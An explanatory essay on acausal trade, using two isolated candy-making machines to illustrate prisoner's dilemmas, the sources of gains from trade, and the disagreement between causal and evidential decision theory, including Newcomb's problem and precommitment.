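# Acausal trade between a Blue and a Red candy-making machine: how the example works

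## What are the two machines, and what choice does each face?

Acausal trade is an exchange in which each side does what the other wants because each predicts the other's behavior, with no causal contact between them. They exchange no goods or messages, and neither learns whether the other did its part. The idea belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and to game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Writers disagree about whether a rational agent would take part in such an exchange. An example with two candy-making machines is simple enough to show where they disagree, with little arithmetic beyond addition.

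### The machines and their material

Blue and Red are machines, each alone in its own world with a fixed stock of material. Each decides once what to build from that material. Blue wants as many blue candies as possible to exist, in any world, and Red wants the same for red candies. A blue candy in Red's world counts as much for Blue as one in its own.

Each machine can make more candy of the other machine's colour than of its own, as would happen if blue dye were scarce in Blue's world and red dye in Red's. Blue has enough material to make 100 blue candies or 300 red ones, and Red has enough to make 100 red or 300 blue. A machine can also split its material, with proportional yields, so Blue could make 50 blue candies and 150 red. Two options are enough to begin with. A machine that *keeps* uses all its material to make candy of its own colour, and a machine that *trades* uses all of it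 to make candy of the other machine's colour.

"Trade" is a slightly odd word for this, because no candies change hands. Two ordinary confectioners in the same position would each make the colour that was easier for them to make and then swap. The 300 red candies that Blue can make will stay in Blue's world, and Red will never see them. Red gains only in the sense that its goal is for red candies to exist, and Blue's candies add to the total.

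In decision theory, an agent's *utility function* is the quantity it maximises. Blue's is the total number of blue candies in both worlds, and Red's is the total number of red ones. Saying that Blue "wants" blue candies is shorthand for saying that it chooses whichever option it calculates will produce the most of them. Red candies neither add to nor subtract from Blue's total, so Blue would make them only as a way to get more blue ones.

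The count has to cover both worlds for Red to have anything to offer Blue. If Blue counted only the candies in its own world, keeping would give it 100 and trading would give it 0, whatever Red did.

A goal that includes a place the machine can never visit may look contrived. The entry *Acausal trade* on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the discussion of the subject, answers the objection that no agent can care about things with which it can never interact by pointing out that people already do. They care about the suffering of strangers in distant countries and of people long dead, and they can be upset by a report that someone has destroyed an ancient artefact even while they doubt the report. These examples show that such caring is possible, though not how strong or common it is. The candy example needs only the possibility, since a designer could build a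 machine to maximise any total that can be written down.

Blue's total is also a plain sum, which keeps the calculations short. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, calls utility functions "additively separable" when each agent's contribution adds to the rest, whatever the other agents do. Blue's function has this property because 100 blue candies built at home are worth 100 to it whether Red builds 300 more blue candies or none. A machine's function would lack this property if it cared about the average quality of all candy everywhere, or valued each further blue candy less as more of them existed elsewhere. The value of its own work would then depend on what happened in the other world, and the numbers below would not hold.

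### What isolation rules out

Two worlds are isolated if nothing done in either can ever affect the other. Blue therefore cannot signal to Red, watch it, reward it or punish it.

Blue and Red can never communicate, even after both have decided. Two people in adjoining locked rooms cannot talk while they decide, but they may meet when the doors open, and expecting to meet can keep each of them honest. Ordinary bargains rely mostly on later consequences like this. A buyer can refuse to pay or go to court, and a cheat loses customers. Blue and Red have no such safeguards. They also cannot deliver in stages, with each waiting for the other's first hundred candies before making more. If one of them fails to do its part, the other will not find out, and could do nothing about it if it did.

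Isolated worlds might be regions of a single universe too far apart for light ever to pass between them, branches of a quantum multiverse, or separate universes with no space in common. In the interpretation of quantum mechanics that the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and the branches then evolve separately. The argument works for all these kinds of worlds because it requires only that they cannot influence each other. Treutlein likewise uses "universes" for any causally disconnected parts of reality, even distant regions of the same space.

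Isolated worlds may still have things in common. Two quantum branches share a past up to the moment they split, and distant regions of one universe may obey the same physical laws. These worlds are still isolated, because isolation requires only that neither machine can causally affect the other.

### The four outcomes

Blue's total is the sum of what it gets from its own world and from Red's world. Its own world contributes 100 if Blue keeps and 0 if Blue trades. Red's world contributes 300 if Red trades and 0 if Red keeps.

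If both machines keep, Blue's total is the 100 blue candies it makes itself. If both trade, Blue makes no blue candies but Red makes 300, so Blue's total is 300. If Blue keeps while Red trades, Blue makes 100 in its own world and Red makes 300 in the other, for a total of 400. If Blue trades while Red keeps, there are no blue candies in either world. Red's totals are the same with the colours exchanged.

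| | Red trades | Red keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue trades** | Blue 300, Red 300 | Blue 0, Red 400 |
| **Blue keeps** | Blue 400, Red 0 | Blue 100, Red 100 |

Game theorists call a table with this pattern a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both stay silent than if both inform.

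In the candy version, refusing means keeping. If Red trades, Blue gets 400 candies by keeping and 300 by trading. If Red keeps, Blue gets 100 by keeping and 0 by trading. Either way, Blue gets 100 more by keeping, because trading would mean giving up the 100 blue candies it could have made. Red faces the same comparison. So each machine seems to have a decisive reason to keep, but if both keep, they get 100 each instead of the 300 each they would get if both traded.

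In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld, who studies interactions between multiple agents at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the dilemma with the same proportions. Two strangers, each caring only about their own winnings, choose between giving themselves $1 and giving the other person $3. Both take the dollar, though each would have received $3 if both had given. Multiplying these amounts by 100 gives the machines' candy payoffs. Filan adds that one can also understand the dilemma by asking who would want to leave a given outcome. If both machines trade, they are both better off than if both keep, but either could go from 300 to 400 by switching to keeping on its own. If both keep, a machine that switched to trading on its own would fall from 100 to 0.

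Each machine can make either *a* candies of its own colour or *b* of the other's. Blue's total is *a* + *b* if it keeps and Red trades, *b* if both trade, *a* if both keep, and 0 if it trades and Red keeps. For any yields where *b* is greater than *a* and *a* is greater than zero, these totals run from highest to lowest and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *b* were smaller than *a*, the machines would do better both keeping than both trading, and there would be no dilemma.

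### What each machine knows

In the simplest form of the example, each machine knows the whole table, including the other's yields and utility function, and is certain that the other exists. Each can also predict the other well. If Red is going to trade, Blue will very probably have predicted it, and vice versa.

These assumptions are generous, because a machine that can receive no signal from another world can't have observed the machine there. It must have learned about it some other way, perhaps by working out from general principles what such a machine would be like. At this stage, the example simply assumes this knowledge. In the wiki's account, too, an agent may learn of the other's existence as part of the scenario, though the entry describes agents that must estimate how likely a suitable partner is to exist as more interesting.

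Each machine can predict the other's choice well, but neither can wait to see it before acting. The predictions don't change the payoffs in the table, so a machine that trades while the other keeps still ends with nothing. But they make it doubtful that Blue can count on the 400. Blue gets it only by keeping while Red trades, and a Red that foresees Blue keeping has no obvious reason to spend its material on blue candies.

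### Published relatives of the example

The candy version has no known published source, and its yields are chosen for illustration. The closest published example is in Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), which describes two causally unconnected agents. Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples, and each can make either one of its own item or ten of the other's.

The LessWrong wiki gives another version in an entry that dates from 2012. Agent T's goal depends mainly on having plenty of time, and agent S's goal depends mainly on having plenty of space. If T is somewhere with a lot of space and little time, it can do little for its own goal but a lot for S's, and S may be in the opposite position. The candy machines are in the same predicament, except that Blue already knows it is in a world poor in blue candy. In the wiki's version, the program is chosen before anyone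 knows where it will run, and the problem is to find the one that would best serve T's goal across all the places T might be.

Trade can benefit both sides even when the two places don't suit different goals. In an example that Treutlein derives from another of Armstrong's cases, Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility goes up by one for every unit that either of them spends on her goal. Spending on Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each place, where *x* units give him a utility of the square root of 2*x*. When each spends everything on their own goal, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.2. If Alice moves one unit to Bob's goal and Bob moves two to Alice's, her utility rises to 11 and his to about 3.9. Bob gains because the first unit spent on his goal in Alice's world adds more to his utility than the last two did in his own.

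The agents also don't need to be certain about each other. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade: Introduction*, sets out a simple model with *N* rooms. The agent in room *i* exists with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and has its own utility function. It acts only in its own room, where it may accept less of what it wants in order to produce more of what another agent wants. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others value. Blue and Red are the case with two rooms, where both agents certainly exist and each knows the other's goal. Armstrong also sets aside the question of how to divide the gains by stipulating that a fair deal benefits both sides equally.

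*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies similar reasoning to humans rather than invented agents. Humans might cooperate in this way with whoever reasons like them elsewhere in a very large universe. Treutlein models that proposal. He describes the participants as being in a prisoner's dilemma with a great many players, because they cannot communicate or enforce an agreement.

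The blogger Scott Alexander describes acausal trade in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-serious essay for April Fools' Day. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between two people in separate rooms, each with a supercomputer running a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can propose a deal in thought and look at the simulation to see whether the other accepts. Alexander then moves the bargain to two superintelligences in different universes, one that wants to protect all sentient beings and one that wants as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser spares a small civilization in its own universe, and in exchange its partner turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. These two have no common unit, so they would somehow have to agree on how many paperclips a civilization is worth. Blue and Red can at least start from an even exchange because their yields match.

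## Why does building the other's candy leave both with more?

If both machines trade, the two worlds end up with 300 blue candies and 300 red ones. If both keep, they end up with only 100 of each. Prediction can't explain the extra 400 candies, because the machines use the same material either way and foreseeing another's choice doesn't give a machine more sugar or dye. A supervisor who could give orders in both worlds would get the same 600 candies by telling each machine to build the other's colour, without any prediction. So the gain must come from what the worlds can produce or from how the machines value it. Prediction matters only to whether the machines can reach that gain without a supervisor.

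In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) compares each possible deal with what would happen if the parties made none, and expects people to accept only deals that each of them ranks at least as high as that default. For Blue and Red, the default is that each keeps making its own candy. In *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) give three reasons why agents who can never reach each other might still improve on the default. Each may be better placed to serve the other's goal, each may get diminishing returns from working on its own goal at home, or one product may serve both goals. They note that the same reasons make ordinary cooperation between people worthwhile.

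### Different yields

With the candy example's standard numbers, both machines gain for the first of these reasons. Each can make 100 candies of its own colour (*a*) or 300 of the other's (*b*), so if they trade, each gets *b* − *a*, or 200, more candies of its own colour.

Both machines gain because each can make more of the other's candy than of its own with the same resources. In Blue's world, making one blue candy means giving up three red ones, while in Red's world it means giving up only a third of a red one. Making a blue candy in Blue's world therefore means giving up nine times as much red candy as making it in Red's. When the machines trade, Red makes all the blue candy and Blue makes all the red.

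A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would, even if the other can make more of it. Suppose that Red's world shrinks to a tenth of its size, so that it can yield only 10 red candies or 30 blue ones, while Blue's can still yield 100 blue or 300 red. Blue can now make more of either colour than Red can. If each machine made only the other's colour, Blue would end up with 30 blue candies instead of 100. But Blue could move a tenth of its material to red, making 90 blue candies and 30 red ones, while Red made 30 blue. There would then be 120 blue candies and 30 red ones, compared with 100 and 10 if each machine made only its own colour. Other splits would also help both, and the machines would somehow have to settle on one.

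Treutlein states that two agents can both gain whenever their worlds differ in the rate at which one agent's benefit can be turned into the other's. The gain may be tiny, though. Suppose each world can make 100 candies of either colour from its main stock, and also has scraps that can make 5 candies, but only of the other machine's colour. Each machine can use its scraps without making fewer candies of its own colour, so the totals of blue and red candies can both rise from 100 to 105. They can't both rise further, because each extra red candy that Blue made would mean one fewer blue candy. Treutlein describes similar cases, in which the agents start so close to the best joint outcome that there is almost nothing to trade.

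The machines' goals must also differ. If Red wanted blue candies too, it would make 300 of them without a trade, and Blue would make 100. That total of 400 would already be the best result for both machines, so they would have no reason to trade.

The forum post *Universes can specialize* applies comparative advantage to whole universes. In its example, a civilisation wants "widgets" but lives in a universe better suited to making "diamonds". If the agents who want diamonds live in universes better suited to making widgets, both groups do better by making what the other wants. The civilisation could also make diamonds for one group while a different group makes widgets for it. The author expects specialisation to be the most important source of gain between universes.

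The author also asked several experts for comments. Anthony DiGiovanni had the impression that people working on acausal trade already knew the idea and treated it as a baseline policy that other economic considerations might modify. Emery Cooper thought universes with different laws of physics could plausibly have strong comparative advantages, but expected products that serve several goals at once to matter a lot. Both were speaking off the cuff, so their remarks show that the idea is familiar but do little to test it.

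*Universes can specialize* expresses doubt that the comparison with a market is exact. Agents in different universes might all pursue one combined goal instead of swapping goods, and comparative advantage might then matter less. In the lopsided example, if both machines maximised the total number of candies, Blue would make 300 red ones and Red would make 30 blue ones. That is the largest possible total, but Blue would have done better by making blue candies itself.

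Yields can also favour each agent's own goal. Oesterheld imagines two monarchs in separate universes, a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples. The queen may be better at making paperclips from a lifetime of practice, and she may not know exactly which kind of staple the king prefers. If the candy machines were like this, *b* would be smaller than *a*, and each machine should make its own candy. Oesterheld doubts that such advantages are usually strong, because agents with very different goals tend to seek the same general resources, such as money and influence. This is a good reply when most of the work is gathering resources, but a weaker one when the hard part is turning steel into the right staple.

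### When a swap gains nothing

Suppose now that each world can yield 100 candies of either colour. Neither machine gains from trading, because only the location of the candies changes. Blue gets 100 blue candies in its own world if both machines keep making their own colour, and the same number in Red's world if they trade.

Partial swaps do no better. If Blue spends a share *s* of its material on red and Red spends a share *t* on blue, Blue's total is 100(1 − *s*) + 100*t* and Red's is 100(1 − *t*) + 100*s*. These totals always add up to 200, so the swap is *zero-sum*, meaning that anything one machine gains, the other loses.

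In the simplest version of Oesterheld's story, the two monarchs are in this position. Each has a hundred tons of steel, and a ton serves either purpose equally well. Each knows that the other exists and that they both use the same decision algorithm. This puts them in an excellent position to predict each other, but Oesterheld concludes that no form of cooperation would benefit them both.

In another version, the more of an item the monarchs make, the more efficiently they make it. A candy machine like this might get 100 candies from using all its material on one colour but only 25 from using half. If both machines split their material evenly, each ends up with 25 candies of its colour in each world, or 50 in total. If each makes only the other's colour, each gets 100, the same as if each had made only its own. Both therefore do best when each machine specialises, and it may as well specialise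 in its own colour.

Different yields don't help if the machines' goals are directly opposed. Suppose Blue wants to maximise the number of blue candies minus the number of red ones, and Red wants the reverse. With the standard numbers, each machine scores 100 − 100 = 0 if both make their own candy, and 300 − 300 = 0 if both make the other's. Trading triples the number of candies but leaves neither machine better off. The original example works only because Blue doesn't mind red candies.

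Short accounts of acausal trade often leave these conditions out. They describe two agents who each do what the other wants and both benefit, as if the benefit followed from the prediction. A fuller story usually includes the actual source of the benefit. In Scott Alexander's story, two superintelligences exchange a small civilization's survival for a star's worth of paperclips. Both gain because the civilization contains little material for paperclips and using up the star harms no sentient being. If the civilization had covered most of its universe, sparing it would have meant giving up far more paperclips than one star could replace.

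### Diminishing returns within each world

Even with equal yields, the machines can gain from trade if each additional candy in a world is worth less to them than the one before. Suppose again that each world can yield 100 candies of either colour, and that Blue's utility is the square root of the number of blue candies in its own world plus the square root of the number in Red's. Red's utility has the same form for red candies. Each machine then gets more utility from candies of its colour split between the two worlds than from the same number in one world.

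If each machine makes only its own color, Blue's utility is √100 + √0, which is 10. If both split their material evenly between the colors, there are 50 blue candies in each world, and Blue's utility is √50 + √50, or about 14.1. There are still 100 blue candies in total, but Blue values them more when they are spread across both worlds. A full swap would put all 100 blue candies in Red's world and bring Blue's utility back to 10.

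Blue gives up the second fifty candies at home, which add about 2.9 to its utility, and gets the first fifty in Red's world, which add about 7.1. The hundredth candy at home adds only about 0.05, while the first blue candy in Red's world adds 1. Red is in the same position, so each machine can give up candies it values less for candies it values more.

The gain depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Treutlein finds larger gains with logarithms than with square roots, which flatten out more slowly. The same happens with candy. If Blue's utility in each world is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of blue candies there, keeping gives it about 4.6 and an even split about 7.9. If having no blue candies anywhere counts as zero, that is a 70 percent improvement, compared with 41 percent for square roots.

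The returns have to diminish separately in each world. Suppose instead that Blue's utility is the square root of the total number of blue candies across both worlds. Keeping gives √100, which is 10. An even split gives √(50 + 50), also 10, and so does a full swap. The square root changes how much Blue values an extra candy, but Blue still prefers a larger total. With equal yields, the blue and red totals always add up to 200, so they can't both rise. The square root also doesn't remove a gain that comes from different yields. With the standard numbers, trading would raise Blue's utility from √100 = 10 to √300 ≈ 17.3.

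Goals with diminishing returns in each world are easy to imagine. Oesterheld describes someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. This person can do either one more unit of good for that cause or 100 units for agents elsewhere who also care about other things, for example by founding a happy society that produces art and science. In another world, already full of interesting things, lives an agent who cares mainly about art, and many beings there still suffer and would be easy to help. Each agent has little useful work left to do for their own cause at home but can easily do the work that the other wants.

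### Candy that counts for both

A third kind of gain comes from making something that both machines want. Suppose each world can yield 100 plain candies of either colour or 80 striped ones, and Blue counts a striped candy as blue while Red counts it as red. If both machines make striped candy, each counts all 160, up from the 100 it would have if each made only its own colour. Both gain, although the two worlds together contain fewer candies.

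Striped candies help as long as each world can produce more than 50 of them. If a world could produce more than 100, there would be no dilemma, because Blue would make stripes for its own benefit whatever Red did. Between 50 and 100, Blue gets fewer candies from its own world by making stripes, so it comes out ahead only if Red makes them too.

In a later part of the series *Acausal trade*, Armstrong gives the example of one agent that likes staples and another that likes green things. They can both make green staples, with almost no loss to either goal. He calls such goals independent and regards them as ideal for trade. Liking staples is equally independent of liking blue things, but liking green things and liking blue things are not independent, because a staple that is entirely green can't also be entirely blue.

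Writers disagree about how often such combinations exist. Oesterheld points out that it may be impossible to combine a paperclip with a staple, whereas the citizens of a society can be both happy and virtuous. *Universes can specialize* accepts that flexible goals allow compromises. For example, someone who wants all sentient beings to have fairly good lives can accept many different kinds of world. The paper suggests that rigid goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, mostly don't allow compromises. Cooper expects more from shared products because many values concern groups of complex minds. The resources used to create those minds could serve several goals at once, and the goals may be partly compatible.

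Even agents with opposed goals can gain by cooperating on something they both value. In one of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out. Both also think well of the charity Oxfam, and each would rather it receive $2,000 than have the original donations go ahead, so they agree to redirect the money. The candy machines could similarly agree to switch to making green candy if each wanted its own colour to outnumber the other's but also valued green candy a little.

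Even with these gains, each machine is still tempted to keep what it has. The table gives Blue's result in each case. "Cooperating" means trading in the first two rows, splitting evenly in the third and making striped candy in the fourth.

| Case | Both keep | Both cooperate | Only Blue keeps | Only Blue cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different yields (100 or 300) | 100 | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Equal yields, plain count | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
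| Equal yields, square root in each world | 10 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| Equal yields, 80 striped candies | 100 | 160 | 180 | 80 |

Every row except the second is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second row, Blue has just as much incentive to keep, but Blue would gain nothing from mutual cooperation even if the machines could guarantee it.

### Can Blue value candies it will never see?

These gains all depend on Blue caring about blue candies in Red's world. One commenter on *Universes can specialize* objects that division of labour depends on moving goods from where people make them to where others want them, and sees no benefit in having someone in another universe make a good that can never arrive. The post's author agrees that the basic argument depends on caring about goods in other universes, but does care about them and expects many others to. A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and (distant)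 AGIs* suspects that much of the scepticism about this kind of cooperation comes from people who care little about distant events. Nguyen and Aldred accept that they assume people care about such events, and that their proposal would have limited practical relevance otherwise.

The objection is right that most ordinary trade depends on delivery. In Ord's example, two children swap packed lunches because each prefers the other's food, and neither would gain if the lunches never changed hands. But people also make deals over things they never receive. Ord imagines Victoria, a vegetarian troubled by the suffering of farm animals, and Paul, who eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fighting poverty. Neither receives anything from the other, since the benefits go to strangers and to animals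 Victoria will never meet. Both are still pleased with the deal because each thinks it makes the world better.

Victoria and Paul can ask each other once a year how it is going, but Blue and Red can't. That makes it harder for the machines to trust each other, but it doesn't change what they want. Checking would tell Victoria whether Paul had eaten meat, but she wants him to stop because animals suffer, whether or not she hears about it. Concern for people long dead is a clearer example, because it can never have any effect.

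The exchange may not appeal to a person who cares only about their own experiences. Another commenter on the same post would take little satisfaction in contemplating things they could never come into contact with. If satisfaction is the goal, the commenter has a good reason to refuse, because an exchange that leaves no trace can't provide any. Oesterheld requires that participants care to some extent about the state of the world, not only about their own mental states or actions. They must also care about what happens where their possible partners live. Someone who doesn't meet these conditions isn't making a mistake in reasoning.

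Some goals can't be advanced from another world, even if they cover what happens there. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants as many named nodes as possible in a network where every node stores the name of every other. A second network in another world wouldn't help, because its nodes wouldn't store the names of those in the first. Blue would have the same problem if it wanted the longest possible unbroken line of blue candies, because none of the blue candies Red made could join Blue's line.

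Concern for other worlds can also be partial. Oesterheld observes that most people from rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and prefer local causes even when money would do more good abroad. Suppose that Blue counts each blue candy in Red's world as a fraction *w* of one at home, while Red still counts all red candies equally. With the standard numbers, a full swap is worth 300*w* to Blue, which is more than the 100 it gets without a swap only if *w* is more than a third.

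Blue can gain from a trade even if it cares less about candies in Red's world, as long as it gives up less. Let *w* be 0.2, so that five blue candies in Red's world are worth one at home to Blue. A full swap would be worth only 60 to Blue, compared with 100 if each machine makes only its own color. But if Blue uses 40 percent of its material to make 120 red candies and Red uses all of its material to make 300 blue ones, Blue has 60 blue candies at home and 300 in Red's world that are worth another 60 to it. Both machines then get 120 instead of 100. Unequal splits like this can benefit both machines as long as *w* is more than a ninth. Below that, any trade that satisfies Blue would leave Red worse off than making only red candies.

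If *w* is zero, Blue counts only the candies in its own world, so it gains nothing from any blue candies Red could make. Red would still value 300 red candies in Blue's world, but it would have nothing to offer Blue in return.

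## Why does a machine that counts only causal effects refuse?

Many decision theorists would advise Blue to keep, even if it counts blue candies in both worlds equally, and would give Red the same advice. Their argument relies only on the payoff table and the isolation of the two worlds.

### The argument for keeping

In the payoff table, Blue gets 100 more blue candies by keeping than by trading, whatever Red does, so it doesn't need to know what Red will choose. Keeping therefore *dominates* trading for Blue, which means it gives a better result in every possible case.

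Arguments from dominance can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying would improve his chances. Blue can't be making this mistake, because the worlds are isolated and nothing it does can make Red more or less likely to trade.

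Imagining an adviser makes the argument more persuasive. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, uses a friend who knows all the relevant facts. Blue's friend would be an observer who could see into both worlds and wanted Blue to get as many blue candies as possible. Whatever the observer saw Red do, they would advise Blue to keep. Blue can work out this advice without hearing it, so the observer doesn't need to exist.

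The argument also holds when the players are identical. Oesterheld discusses a game with 20 players, adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which each can either take $5 or give $2 to every other player. Everyone gets $38 if all give and $5 if all take, but each player is $5 better off taking, whatever the others do. This remains true if the other 19 are exact copies of the player. Oesterheld accepts that taking still dominates in that case, but he favours giving.

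### Causal decision theory

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The Stanford entry gives several formulas for it, including one that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981:

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*K<sub>i</sub>*) × U(*K<sub>i</sub>* and *A*)

EU(*A*) is the expected utility of an act *A*. Each *K<sub>i</sub>* is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what it does. P is the agent's probability for that hypothesis, and U is the utility of doing *A* if the hypothesis is true. The agent multiplies P by U for each hypothesis, adds the results and picks the act with the highest total.

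Blue needs only two hypotheses: that Red will trade whatever Blue does, and that Red will keep whatever Blue does. If Blue gives the first a probability of *r*, then:

- Keeping has an expected utility of 400*r* + 100(1 − *r*), which is 100 + 300*r*.
- Trading has an expected utility of 300*r* + 0(1 − *r*), which is 300*r*.

Blue expects 100 more candies from keeping than from trading for every value of *r*. If it is 99 percent sure that Red will trade, it expects 397 candies from keeping and 297 from trading. If it is only 1 percent sure, it expects 103 and 3.

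*Evidential decision theory* (EDT), the main rival of CDT, disputes using the same *r* for both acts. It uses the probability that Red trades given each of Blue's acts. Red is a good predictor, so if Blue learned that it was going to trade, it would become much more confident that Red was too. EDT can therefore favour trading. An evidential theorist will object in particular to the figure of 3 candies, since a Blue that learned it was going to trade would expect close to 300.

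Causal theorists reply that an act can be evidence of something without helping to cause it. If someone tosses a coin with an unknown bias and gets heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it doesn't affect that toss. Similarly, Blue's trading would be a good sign about Red's world, but its only effect would be to leave Blue with 100 fewer candies.

### Newcomb's problem

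*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced this disagreement to the philosophical literature through a puzzle invented by the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that one, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

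Taking both boxes dominates, since it yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. But people who take one box usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. If the predictor is right 95 percent of the time, taking one box yields $950,000 on average and taking both yields $51,000. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that professional philosophers were split in a 2020 survey, with 39.0 percent choosing both boxes and 31.2 percent choosing one.

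Lewis (1979) argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that a prisoner's dilemma between similar players is a version of Newcomb's problem. In his example, two separated prisoners can each take or decline $1,000, and each receives a further $1 million if and only if the other declines. In Newcomb's problem, you receive the million if and only if the predictor expects you to decline the $1,000. Lewis tries to show that this difference is superficial.

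He first argues that the prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, because all that matters is that the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could support one. One very good process would be to put a replica of you in a replica of your situation and see what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person who faces the same choice, such as the other prisoner, so the other prisoner's decision can replace the predictor.

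The replica can also be a poor one. Lewis calculates that, if the value of money is proportional to its amount, the two ways of reasoning lead to different choices whenever the process is right, on average, more than 50.05 percent of the time. The threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For the candy machines, r is 100/300, so the threshold is two thirds.

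The 100 blue candies that Blue can make for itself correspond to the thousand dollars, and the 300 that Red might make correspond to the million. Red faces the same problem with the colours swapped. Lewis would take the thousand in both of his cases, no matter how similar the prisoners are or how certain they are that they will decide alike. By his reasoning, Blue should make the 100 blue candies for itself even if it is sure that Red will make the matching choice. He also holds that anyone who would take only one box because the predictor is reliable should cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, since the two positions are "one opinion in two guises".

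### "Why aren't you rich?"

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem object that those who take both end up with less money. A similar objection can be made against machines that follow CDT. Across many pairs like Blue and Red, all good at predicting each other, each machine ends up with 100 candies of its colour if both follow CDT, and 300 if both trade.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers that he and others who take both boxes never had the chance to get a million. The opaque box was empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The textbook chapter compares this to air travel. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich. In the candy example, a machine that trades and ends up with 300 would have had 400 if it had kept, while a machine that keeps and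 ends up with 100 would have had nothing if it had traded. The causal theorist concludes that the machine that kept made the better choice from a worse pair of options.

This reply suits Newcomb's problem better than it suits the candy example. Newcomb's predictor pays people to pass up $1,000, so a causal theorist can naturally complain that the game is rigged. Red, if it trades, does so to get more red candies. The causal theorist can still say that Blue doesn't control which kind of Red it faces, and that this is all the argument needs. But two machines of the same kind produce the poor result between them, so it is harder to blame on an eccentric third party.

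Some causal theorists also separate the act from the disposition behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that a rational person should prepare for Newcomb's problem by becoming disposed to take one box, even though taking one box would be irrational. The person gets the $1 million for having that disposition, and taking only one box just gives up another $1,000.

Lewis admits that the argument about riches ends in a standoff. He had hoped to show that everyone, whatever their theory, must agree that a good enough predictor could reward irrationality. He imagines a predictor who announces a reward for whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards. But anyone who believed the announcement would expect that choice to pay best, which would make it rational by those standards, so the story contradicts itself. Evidential theorists can therefore consistently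 deny that a predictor could foreseeably reward what they consider irrational, and can still treat the millions as a sign that they are right. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, grants that causal theorists have a consistent explanation of why they are poorer, but doesn't find it very satisfying.

### Committing in advance

If machines disposed to trade get better results, perhaps Blue should acquire that disposition before it has to choose. Causal theorists have no objection to this in general. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* gives the example of a blackmailer who can predict his victim and demands $100. He loses a little by making the threat, so he makes it only if he expects the victim to pay. A victim who commits in advance never to pay therefore receives no threat. The commitment helps the victim by changing what the blackmailer does,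 which is an ordinary causal effect.

Commitment can also help with Newcomb's problem, if it comes before whatever the prediction is based on. Someone who knows that the predictor will examine them tomorrow has a causal reason to bind themselves tonight to taking one box. In Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a causal reasoner that can write the code of a new agent, and expects that agent to face Newcomb's problem, would write one that follows a different rule from its own. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor relies on a person's DNA at birth, CDT favours taking both boxes, judged from any later time.

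Binding can also protect an agent from its own later choices. Meacham retells a story by the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking each piece is better than refusing it, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If Eve could bind herself at the start to stop after, say, a thousand pieces, CDT would let her, and she would stay in Eden with almost the whole apple.

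Neither benefit is available to Blue. Suppose Blue could fit a lock that would force it to trade. Red can't see the lock, and fitting it has no effect on Red's prediction, so Blue gives the same probability *r* to Red's trading either way. Blue expects 300*r* candies with the lock and 100 + 300*r* without it, since it can then keep instead of trading. By causal reasoning, the lock leaves Blue 100 candies worse off. It can't save Blue from a bad series of later choices either, because Blue chooses only once. Greater willpower wouldn't help, since a machine that follows CDT would never plan to trade.

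Fitting the lock a million years earlier makes no difference if the worlds were already isolated. Quantum branches are a partial exception because they share a past. If someone who valued both colours wrote the program from which both machines descend, they could make both machines trade by adding that instruction before the branches split. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes that CDT might lead to something like this cooperation between such branches.

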